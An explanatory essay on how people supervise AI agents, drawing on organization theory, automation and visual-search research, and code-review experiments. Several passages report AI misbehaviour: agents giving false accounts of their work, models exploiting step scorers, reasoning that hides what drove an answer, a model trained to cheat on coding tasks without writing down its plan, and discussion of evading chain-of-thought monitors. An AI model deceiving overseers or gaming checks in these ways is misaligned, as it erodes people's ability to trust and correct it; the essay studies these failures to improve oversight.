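A supervisor can approve every step and still get a bad result if the supervisor and the agent overlook the same rule. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed step-by-step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was right. A model in training could also learn to exploit the program that scored the steps.

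Ought's first reason is also weaker for mathematics than it used to be. Ought listed theoretical research among the tasks without usable outcomes, but proof checkers have since made the outcome of a mathematical project easy to test, at least once someone has read the statement being proved. Better measuring tools can therefore give a task a usable outcome that it previously lacked.

Later versions of the idea are meant to keep the benefit of foresight without requiring the supervisor to dictate the method. The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on process based supervision* links Ought's proposal to a 2025 training method called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." In MONA, an overseer scores each step with its long-term consequences in mind, and the agent gets no reward for what the step leads to later. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to pursue a long plan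 that the overseer doesn't understand.

### Two questions from organization theory

Managers had to choose between supervising behavior and measuring results long before AI. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi argued that the choice depends on how well an organization can measure the outcome and how well it understands the procedure that produces it. A factory that makes tin cans knows exactly what each worker should do, so it can supervise behavior. A fashion boutique can't write down what makes a good buyer, but it can count sales.

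The table applies Ouchi's questions to four tasks for an agent.

| | Procedure well understood | Procedure poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome easy to measure** | Copy invoices into a spreadsheet: check whichever is cheaper | Make a slow program faster: check the result |
| **Outcome hard to measure** | Find every published trial of a drug: check the procedure | Advise on entering a new market: neither check is enough |

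For the invoices, the reviewer can compare the spreadsheet's total with the bank statement. The totals can match even if a supplier's name is misspelled or two errors cancel out, so a few spot checks are sensible. For the slow program, the reviewer can time the new version and compare its output with the old one's, without having to judge how the agent made it faster.

The search for drug trials is different because the finished list doesn't show which trials are missing. Librarians do know how to search properly, so a reviewer can check the search itself if the agent also reports the databases, the search terms and the reason for each exclusion. Reviewing only the list would be almost useless here, however long the reviewer spent on it.

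Advice on a new market may take years to prove right or wrong, and luck affects the result. Ouchi's example of such work was a research laboratory, and his answer was to choose and train people until they shared the organization's aims. People who delegate to an agent have no obvious equivalent. It is safer for them to give the agent the parts of the work that belong elsewhere in the table, such as collecting competitors' prices, and make the decision themselves.

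Kathleen Eisenhardt tested related ideas in *Control: Organizational and Economic Approaches* (1985) by asking why some shops pay sales staff a salary and others a commission. She treated information about behavior as something a firm can buy, for example by hiring more supervisors. With AI agents, software records every step almost for free, and the work lies in reading the record. In her theory, a commission also makes the salesperson share the risk. An AI agent loses nothing when it returns bad work, so the comparison is limited.

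### What the product leaves out

The table assumes that the outcome is the product the person asked for, but an agent with access to files and accounts can also change things that nobody asked about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The build succeeds and the finished program may work perfectly, but during the build the component reads the user's private login key and changes a system settings file.

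Side effects like these are common among known failures. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and 42 percent of those they analyzed for impact involved harm outside the project folder. In cases where it was known whether the user noticed, most noticed at once, 10 percent noticed only later, and 8 percent never did. The true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher, because somebody has to notice a failure before it can be reported.

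A result can also omit the assumptions behind it, as the aquarium answer of $310 did. Asking the agent to list its assumptions helps with the ones it treated as choices, such as a travel date, but helps less with a rule it overlooked. The result and its citations don't show which sources the agent never opened, but a knowledgeable reviewer can notice from a search log that an obvious database is missing.

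### Staging, sandboxes and undo

Software can keep final review from coming too late by delaying the effects of an agent's actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes last year's tax records. On an ordinary computer, the records are gone before the person reviews the result. With staging, the system puts the deletion in a holding area and leaves the original file alone. At the end, the person sees a list of changes and either commits them, which applies them to the actual folder, or rejects them.

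YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, combines staging with two other tools. It saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can check what changed and undo it if something looks wrong. It also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, and lets the user adjust the rules as the agent works. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents found and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and staging held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

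These results show that staging preserves the chance to stop an error, but not how often people take that chance. A change that looked appropriate to the agent may look appropriate to a tired reviewer too, especially in a list of 200 changes.

A sandbox limits which files an agent's commands can reach. It contains damage but doesn't prevent it, since the agent can still delete anything inside. A strict sandbox also blocks legitimate work. Many products then offer to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. Filters that block dangerous commands recognize only some of the many commands an agent can use to delete a file.

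Some agent actions can't be fully undone. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, 31 percent were easy to repair, 29 percent took substantial effort and 40 percent involved permanent loss. Backups would have prevented some of that loss, but they don't help once an agent has sent a password to a stranger. Canceling the password limits later harm but doesn't undo the disclosure. Emails, public posts and nonrefundable payments can't be fully undone either, nor can changes to another company's database unless that company offers a way to reverse them.

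This suggests dividing an agent's actions by whether they can be held in staging. File edits, draft emails and unsubmitted forms can wait for one review at the end. Sending messages, making payments and reading secrets need a check beforehand. For secrets, the check has to come before the agent opens the file.

Public descriptions of agent systems contain little about where checkpoints go or how recovery works. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other documents, chosen for their detail. They found clear descriptions of traces in 37, of where checkpoints go in 6 and of recovery in 2. Some products may have recovery tools that these documents leave out.

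### Whether a trace is a true record

When the finished result isn't enough, reviewers usually turn to the trace. The software around the agent logs part of it, such as the commands the agent ran, the pages it loaded and the error messages it received. The agent writes the rest, including its stated reasons, progress notes and closing summary.

Logged events are hard for the agent to falsify if it can't edit the log, but they can still mislead. In the malicious build, a complete log of commands would contain one ordinary build command and nothing about the stolen key. A list of the files that the command read and changed would reveal the theft. A log of clicks can also mislead when it doesn't match what was on the screen, as with the July dates.

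The agent's own account deserves less trust. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent, acknowledged the harm in 21 percent, and gave a false account in 11 percent, such as invented test results or recovery steps that didn't exist. A summary that reports no problems is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

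A model's stated reasoning can describe every event correctly and still omit what determined its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that the hint had caused the switch and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a reader can't assume that longer reasoning is more complete.

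Monitoring a model's written reasoning works better on harder tasks. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a model can easily hide its use of a hint because it can use the hint without writing anything down. When they made harmful tasks difficult enough to require written reasoning, the models had trouble keeping their intentions out of it. Long agent tasks often require written reasoning too, which is a reason to keep it in the trace.

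Training can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. In a 2025 OpenAI study, Baker and colleagues penalized a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plan. Developers who reward reasoning for looking good may therefore end up with less informative traces.

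All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the exact rates will differ for newer ones. The method of the hint experiment is still useful for testing an agent's explanation. If the agent says it recommended the annual pass because of the price, the family can check the log to confirm that it opened the price page. To find out whether the price affected the recommendation, they would have to run the task again with a different price and see whether the recommendation changes.

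## Laboratory studies of people supervising automated machines

Engineers and psychologists measured how well people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called the arrangement they studied supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives feedback, while the computer does the continuous work. A pilot who sets an altitude and lets the autopilot fly to it is a supervisor in this sense, and so is someone who asks an agent to fix a bug.

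Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, described the errors pilots can make in each role. Automation had reduced incorrect control actions, but pilots more often failed to act when they should have. They could also fail to notice that an instruction had gone wrong. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway.

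### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to agree. Under management by exception, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the person objects in time. An agent that requests permission before acting is using management by consent. An email program is using management by exception if it holds a message for 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it.

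*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they preferred management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot approves. Most of those who preferred it said they wanted to stay in control. Preferences shifted toward management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot intervenes, when the pilots imagined high time pressure, a heavy workload or an unimportant task. Automation had surprised 78 percent of them at some point.

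Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether consent gives pilots the control they want. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction itself had incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction in the wrong way. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out the instruction wrongly, and they were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected.

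Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Olson's (1999) dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in the automation was associated with poor detection, as was high trust in air traffic control. A pilot who distrusts the system still has to know what to look for. Likewise, a person who distrusts an agent may still approve its build command if they don't know that the build will also read a login key.

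Whether management by consent or by exception works better seems to depend on how busy the operator is. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments on people controlling several drones at once. In two studies by Ruff and colleagues, operators controlled up to four simulated drones. They performed better, were more aware of the situation and trusted the automation more when it needed their consent to act than when it acted unless they objected. But the paper also cites experiments in which performance under consent fell sharply as workload rose, and one in which management by exception improved the scheduling and execution of tasks.

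People can also start to consent out of habit. In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, operators supervised four, six or eight simulated combat drones that proposed their own plans. The proposals were usually correct, and operators came to accept them automatically. With more automation, they attacked more objects that were not targets.

Management by exception has a worse failure, because the machine's action goes ahead if the person does nothing. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to veto each engagement. Cummings and colleagues blame automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. They also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the crews lacked training, so we can't tell from this case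 how much harm the veto arrangement did by itself.

Even an alert supervisor may not know when to object. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for that evidence leaves little time to act on it. Staging an agent's file changes, as in the previous section, removes much of this dilemma because the supervisor can wait for the evidence while the changes are still reversible.

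### Why people stop watching a machine that works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

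After about 20 minutes, people working with automation of constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency. Other participants, who only had to monitor the system, detected failures very well, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

So these people could still monitor, but they had moved their attention to the tasks that plainly needed it, which is usually reasonable. Most people who delegate to an agent also have other work to do, since they delegated to save time. Watching a live trace while doing other work resembles the condition in which monitoring failed. Setting aside ten minutes for a review is closer to the condition in which it succeeded, although nobody in the experiment had to judge a document.

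A person who does notice a failure may still be slow to deal with it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules. When the system failed, people who had depended on full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. The full-automation group had seen the relevant facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

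*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found the same conflict. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine went from analyzing information to choosing an action, which almost every AI agent does. The analysis summarized effects by statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of the losses than for their size.

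This is an argument for giving people who supervise agents some real decisions during the task. Choosing between two plans keeps a person working on the problem, while scrolling through a log may not. But it also takes time that automation was supposed to save.

### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied what psychologists call the prevalence effect, in which people doing a visual search miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

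The earlier formula for time per error caught assumed that people stay just as alert when errors become rare. If reviewers of agents' work instead missed errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues reported, they would accept 3.5 errors in every 100 results when 50 percent of results contained errors, and 0.3 when 1 percent did. Accepted errors would fall only about twelvefold while errors fell fiftyfold, and the time spent per error caught would grow 66-fold.

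Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes in people when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing something. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. If H is the share of targets reported and F is the share of false alarms, then

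d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Take a reviewer with d′ = 2. With a neutral criterion of 0, the reviewer catches 84 percent of errors and wrongly refuses 16 percent of good work. If the criterion rises to 0.7, the reviewer catches 62 percent and refuses 4 or 5 percent. The reviewer is just as able as before but now needs more convincing.

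Caruso and colleagues found this change in criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. This may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

Raising the criterion is sometimes right. If 1 result in 100 is wrong and a missed error does as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion for the reviewer in the example is about 2.3, which catches only 10 percent of errors. If a missed error does 50 times as much harm, the best criterion is about 0.34, which catches 75 percent. A low detection rate may therefore mean that the reviewer has misjudged the harm, or that the reviewer judges it as everyone else does and is sensibly unwilling to reject good work.

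People also sometimes miss targets because pressing "nothing there" has become a habit and they answer too fast. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 percent of searches and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A better sense of the consequences of errors would not help a reviewer whose attention has wandered.

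The effect found in students searching artificial suitcases also appears in radiologists reading breast scans. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. They knew the session was a study, which may account for part of the improvement.

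People also tend to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Someone who reviews an agent's work every day may likewise learn to spot its usual mistakes but still often miss the rare ones.

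### Planting errors on purpose

Most attempts to remove the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers have forced people to wait before answering, shown them which parts of the screen they had not yet looked at, and split the display in two. None of these removed the effect. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did remove it, but then they picked something even when there was no target. When researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

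Showing people more targets has worked better. Wolfe's group interrupted a long search with a burst of images, half of which contained targets, and told people after each answer whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also raised more false alarms.

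Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the search instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Ten percent of the real searches contained a target, and the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 250 real searches. This worked about as well as the concentrated burst and did not increase false alarms. Airports already do something similar with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was fake.

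In the second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. People looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, but they did not inspect more of the screen. A company that plants wrong totals in its agents' spreadsheets should therefore expect its reviewers to get better at finding wrong totals, but they may not get better at catching unfamiliar errors.

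The gain was also modest. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68 to about 76 percent. With 30 real targets in 150 searches, that is about two more targets found, and it required 50 additional searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen the images, so a second reviewer may be as good a use of the same time.

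Raising the error rate a reviewer sees from 1 to 10 percent requires adding 10 results with planted errors to every 100 real ones, which means about 10 percent more reviewing. Someone must also make the errors believable and ensure they never reach a customer.

I think planted errors are more useful for measuring how well reviewers catch errors than for helping them catch more. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind is about 70 percent, give or take 20 points, which can't be calculated from an approval log.

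### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine can work before it needs attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person then takes to put it right. The formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. While the person deals with one agent, the other four are working.

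That leaves the person no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each agent in the example takes 5 minutes in every 25, or 20 percent of the person's time, so a 70 percent limit allows only three agents.

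Cummings and Mitchell also point out that machines have to wait. Two may need help at once, or the person may not notice that one needs help. They add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each agent in the example waits an average of 5 minutes, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

In an experiment to measure how long drones waited for an operator's attention, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defenses. Each person used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones a person could supervise by 36 percent for the version that needed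 only vetoes and by up to 67 percent for the others. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. This backfired because operators became so absorbed in fixing the predicted problems that they lost track of the drones. A dashboard for several coding agents could easily distract its users in the same way.

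Longer tasks do not necessarily let a person supervise more agents. Suppose an agent works four times as fast as a human expert, and reading its record takes a tenth of the time the expert would need for the task. The agent then works 2.5 times as long as the person reads, so the fan-out is 3.5 whether the task would take the expert one hour or 40. The agent finishes the 40-hour task in 10 hours, so if a final review takes only one hour, the fan-out rises to 11. But the formula, like the model of checking times, gives a better result for a person who approves everything at a glance.

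### Whether using agents wears away the skill to check them

Complacency can set in within half an hour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervisors also lose skill more gradually, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the hardest cases. People who delegate their work to agents stop exercising the judgment they need to check it, and beginners may never acquire that judgment.

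They cite studies of sustained AI use that report weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with language models, and research showing that experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

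None of this evidence directly measures whether months of supervising agents make a person worse at finding their errors. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the rate at which a supervisor detects errors. A developer who takes shortcuts may have lost the ability to check carefully, or may have decided that careful checking isn't worth the time. Poor performance does not have to mean lost skill, since participants monitored well when they had no other task. The distinction affects the remedy, because protected time would help a developer who is saving effort but not one who can no longer follow the code.

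Mitchell and colleagues also infer a potential feedback loop from how training works and from research on models that flatter their users. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer trains the next model on such approvals, the model learns to write confident plans that are easy to skim, and supervisors check them even less. The loop depends on developers treating approval as a sign of success, so training on independently verified outcomes would weaken it.

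They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorize, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. This reply is more convincing for action approval than for final review, where the user does evaluate a returned result. Better explanations and logs would not solve the problem, they argue, because people need the same weakened skills to use them, and explanations can increase misplaced trust.

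Their proposed remedies include planted errors, breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI. This last measure addresses skill loss most directly, but it takes up some of the time that the agent saves. A study could test whether it is worth that time by giving two groups the same planted errors before and after six months in which only one group keeps practicing by hand.

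### From radar screens to documents and code

Some of these results depend on features that agent work lacks. In classic vigilance studies, a signal appeared briefly, and an observer who looked away could miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays until the reader moves on. A document or code change also stays, so the reviewer can reread it, search it, run it or ask a colleague, none of which a pilot can do easily during a descent. The screening studies are therefore a better guide to final review than the radar studies, and the cockpit studies apply mainly to live monitoring and rapid approvals.

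Reviewing a document is also harder than screening because the reviewer doesn't know what an error will look like. A person looking for a T knows its shape, but an error in a report can be a wrong date, a false assumption or a source that the agent never opened, and a missing source can't be seen on the page. The miss rates for letters and suitcases do not estimate how many errors people miss in contracts or code.

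The prevalence effect may also be smaller when people review an agent's reports, because they seldom find out right away whether they were right to approve one. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. The lack of feedback also makes it harder to learn which errors the agent tends to make.

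The competition for attention probably carries over best to supervising AI agents, because it does not depend on what is on the screen. A person with a meeting to prepare has the same reason to neglect a reliable coding agent as a pilot has to neglect a reliable gauge. Supervisors of agents also need to know what to expect. A reviewer who has written down which files a change should touch can notice an extra one, much as a pilot who knows what the autopilot should do next can notice when it does something else. Unlike a gauge reading, however, an agent's work often comes with an explanation of why it is correct, and none of the cockpit or search experiments tested how a fluent explanation affects the person checking the work.

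## Experiments on code review

Researchers have studied code review more than any other kind of final review. One programmer finishes a change to a program, and another, who usually did not watch the work, decides whether to accept it. Software companies do this every day, so researchers have plenty of experienced reviewers to recruit. Bacchelli (2022) cites a survey in which about 70 percent of developers spent two to eight hours a week reviewing code. Researchers can also plant a bug in a change and record which reviewers find it.

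Programmers on GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, call a proposed change a pull request. The reviewer sees a short description and a list of the changed files, usually in alphabetical order. For each file, the old version is on the left and the new one on the right, often with only a few unchanged lines around each edit. The reviewer can comment on any line, ask for corrections or approve the change. The page doesn't show what the author tried and gave up, or which other files the author read. Reviewers usually see an agent's changes on the same kind of page.

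### More reviewers or less code

Before such tools existed, companies held formal inspections, in which several reviewers met to go through the code. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether adding reviewers or sessions would find more defects. The reviewers were professional developers inspecting a commercial product they were building. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code to a team of one, two or four reviewers. Some pieces then went to a second team, with or without repairs in between. These choices had no significant effect on how well the developers found defects, but some combinations made inspections take much longer. The setting was unusually realistic, but because nobody had planted the defects, nobody knew how many the reviewers missed.

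The amount of code makes a clearer difference. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The small change showed 31 lines of new code and contained 3 defects. One large change showed 233 lines and contained 10 defects, and the other showed 490 lines and contained 9. Reviewers found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones.

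Some defects are easier to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers noticed a single type of mistake, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers noticed it. Of the 25 reviewers whose first large change was the 490-line one, 9 noticed one such mistake in it.

Reviewers also read the large changes much faster. Based on the average times, they spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 7 on the 233-line change and 3 on the 490-line one. At 16 seconds per line, the longest change would have taken over two hours instead of 24 minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because everyone did the small review first and spent part of it getting used to the software. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the large changes overloaded people's memory or people put less effort into each line.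 More time would help in the second case, and time spent was the best predictor of how many defects a person found.

Forty-five of the participants also took a memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores correlated modestly (0.24) with finding defects that require combining information from separate parts of the code. For all other defects the correlation was practically zero. Finding the error with the toddler's ticket in the aquarium example also requires combining information, because the rule about small children is on one page and the sum is somewhere else.

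An agent could split a large change into small ones, and *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment that tested such splitting with 28 developers. Splitting a change into coherent parts reduced false alarms, but the developers found no more of the real defects. A split change still contains all the same code, whereas Baum and colleagues' small change was less work in total.

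### Changing the order

Reordering the files takes almost no effort. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, about two thirds of them software developers, to review a code change with five short files. The first file contained one bug and the last contained an unrelated one, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, who should have received it. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The other bug applied the wrong shipping cost to orders from the UK. It was found by 26 of 50 people when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first file was on people's screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters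 of the participants thought position had made no difference to whether they found the bugs.

Across both bugs, one group found 52 percent and the other 44 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. So the order of the files seems to affect which bug people find more than how many they find. This is still useful to someone who knows which file is riskiest, but an agent that has overlooked an error has no particular reason to put the file containing it first.

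Fregnan and colleagues also found that earlier files attract more comments in real pull requests. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) warns against treating comments as a measure of effectiveness, because a reviewer can pay attention to a file and still miss its defects.

Baum and colleagues tried a more elaborate reordering that keeps related pieces of code together. In the most realistic comparison, 18 people found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but the results varied too much to rule out chance. Across the whole experiment, 26 people thought the badly ordered change was more complicated and 13 thought the opposite. A good order may at least make reviewing less unpleasant, since most people who gave up during the large reviews had a bad order.

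Some programmers recommend reading the tests first. Tests are small programs that run the main code and check its results, so they can show a reviewer what the code is meant to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on this with 92 participants, most of them developers. Some saw the tests first, some the production code (the code that users run) first, and some only the production code. The researchers planted both bugs and maintainability problems, such as misleading names, which make code harder to work on later.

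| Average share found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability problems in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |
| Average review time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

People who read the tests first found more than twice as many bugs in the tests but fewer than half as many maintainability problems in the production code, so reading the tests first shifted attention from the production code to the tests. The other differences were not statistically significant.

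This could be a good trade when an agent wrote both the code and the tests, because a reviewer who relies on passing tests needs to know that those tests check the right thing. But in the project records behind *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), only about a quarter of reviewers commented on a test file first. The table's last column shows that people who never saw the tests found about as many production bugs as people who did, so giving a reviewer of an agent's work more material doesn't necessarily help.

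### Telling reviewers what to look for

Of the easy changes, a short instruction produced the largest gain. In an experiment reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. If the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

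One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a software vulnerability. One of those three also had to work through a general checklist of 22 items, and another had to work through a list of 7 items chosen to fit the code. Both lists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
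|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds. The detection rate across both flaws rose about four and a half times, from 12 percent to 54 percent. Adding checklists to the instruction made no significant difference.

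The reviewers' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Reviewers who missed the logged password when they hadn't been given the instruction most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. An instruction can redirect attention, but it can't supply missing knowledge, which was the most common reason reviewers gave for missing the outdated method, with or without the instruction.

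We can't tell from this experiment whether the instruction raised detection overall or moved attention toward security, because Braz and colleagues had removed other problems from the code. In ordinary work, reviewers who concentrated on security might miss other bugs, such as a wrong discount. The analysis also left out false alarms, so some of the gain may have come from reviewers being more willing to report anything suspicious. A few more false alarms would usually be acceptable if they helped catch a serious security flaw.

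Each person also did only one review. An instruction to "check for security problems" may lose its effect if reviewers see it above every change for a year. A company could reserve it for changes that handle passwords or payments.

The evidence on checklists in general is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study where students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and several others that found no significant difference. A later University of Zurich study of about 70 people concluded that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. A checklist probably helps most when it reminds people of something they know but wouldn't have thought of. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the one-sentence instruction had already given reviewers that reminder.

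### How far to trust the detection rates

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than ordinary code. Baum and colleagues' 233-line change had a defect roughly every 23 lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad." Researchers do this because, with one bug in a thousand lines, they would need many more participants to measure anything. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the baggage and breast-screening studies showed, so reviewers may do worse in ordinary work.

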